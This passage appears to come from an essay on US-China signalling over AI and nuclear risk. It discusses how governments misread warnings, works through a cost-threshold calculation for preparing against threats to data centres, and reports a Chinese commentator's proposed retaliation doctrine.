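Beijing had other reasons to agree. The statement required no inspections and did not limit China's nuclear forces. In July 2024 China had suspended official talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan, so a modest statement on AI may have been one of the few nuclear agreements still possible. The expert talks may have helped, but the fact that they came first does not show that they did. Participants who claim credit have the same interest in stressing their achievements as Millionshchikov had when he defended Pugwash. Their claims would be much stronger if they could name a Chinese official who used an argument from one of the meetings in the negotiations.

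### Two ways to be wrong

A government can ignore a real warning because it distrusts the person who brings it. In October 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. American officials discounted the message, partly because they thought Panikkar was too sympathetic to Beijing. Chinese forces attacked later that month.

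The opposite mistake is to see government influence where there is none, and Americans make it too. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, described a theory that Chinese propaganda was partly behind local opposition to American data centres, and called it far-fetched to think that China was meaningfully driving that opposition. People who live next to a planned data centre have their own reasons to object.

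A government deciding whether to prepare for an attack should compare the harm of ignoring a real threat with the harm of preparing for a false one. Suppose ignoring a real threat to its data centres would do China 50 units of harm, while preparing for a threat that did not exist would do 5. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 5/55, or 9 per cent. If the analyst treats any official involvement as a real threat, the 17 per cent chance of involvement that remained after Washington's silence is enough. China can therefore reasonably prepare for an attack even if it thinks a report is probably private opinion.

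But preparations can alarm the other side. If China's preparations led Washington to prepare too, China's loss from a false alarm might be 20, and the threshold for preparing would rise to 20/70, or 29 per cent. China would then do nothing after silence (17 per cent) but prepare after a disavowal (30 per cent). In this example Washington would have done better to say nothing in public and let an expert explain in private.

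The cost also depends on which preparations a government chooses. Beijing could have asked about the report at the September talks at almost no cost, while moving data centres underground would be very expensive.

Hu wanted China to treat an American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. It would respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and firing conventionally armed intercontinental missiles at the American mainland. He also wanted China to expand its arsenal to more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. He wrote that his aim was to prevent war by making people like Stokes afraid even to think of a strike.

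Hu offered this as a private citizen and noted that neither side's officials discuss such scenarios in public. American analysts now have to interpret him in turn. He holds no office, but he ran a party newspaper for years, and Chinese censors could have removed his article. Their decision to leave it up shows at most that they tolerated it. Hu also hoped that Chinese think tanks would answer CNAS with their own proposals, which would give Washington more unofficial threats to interpret.
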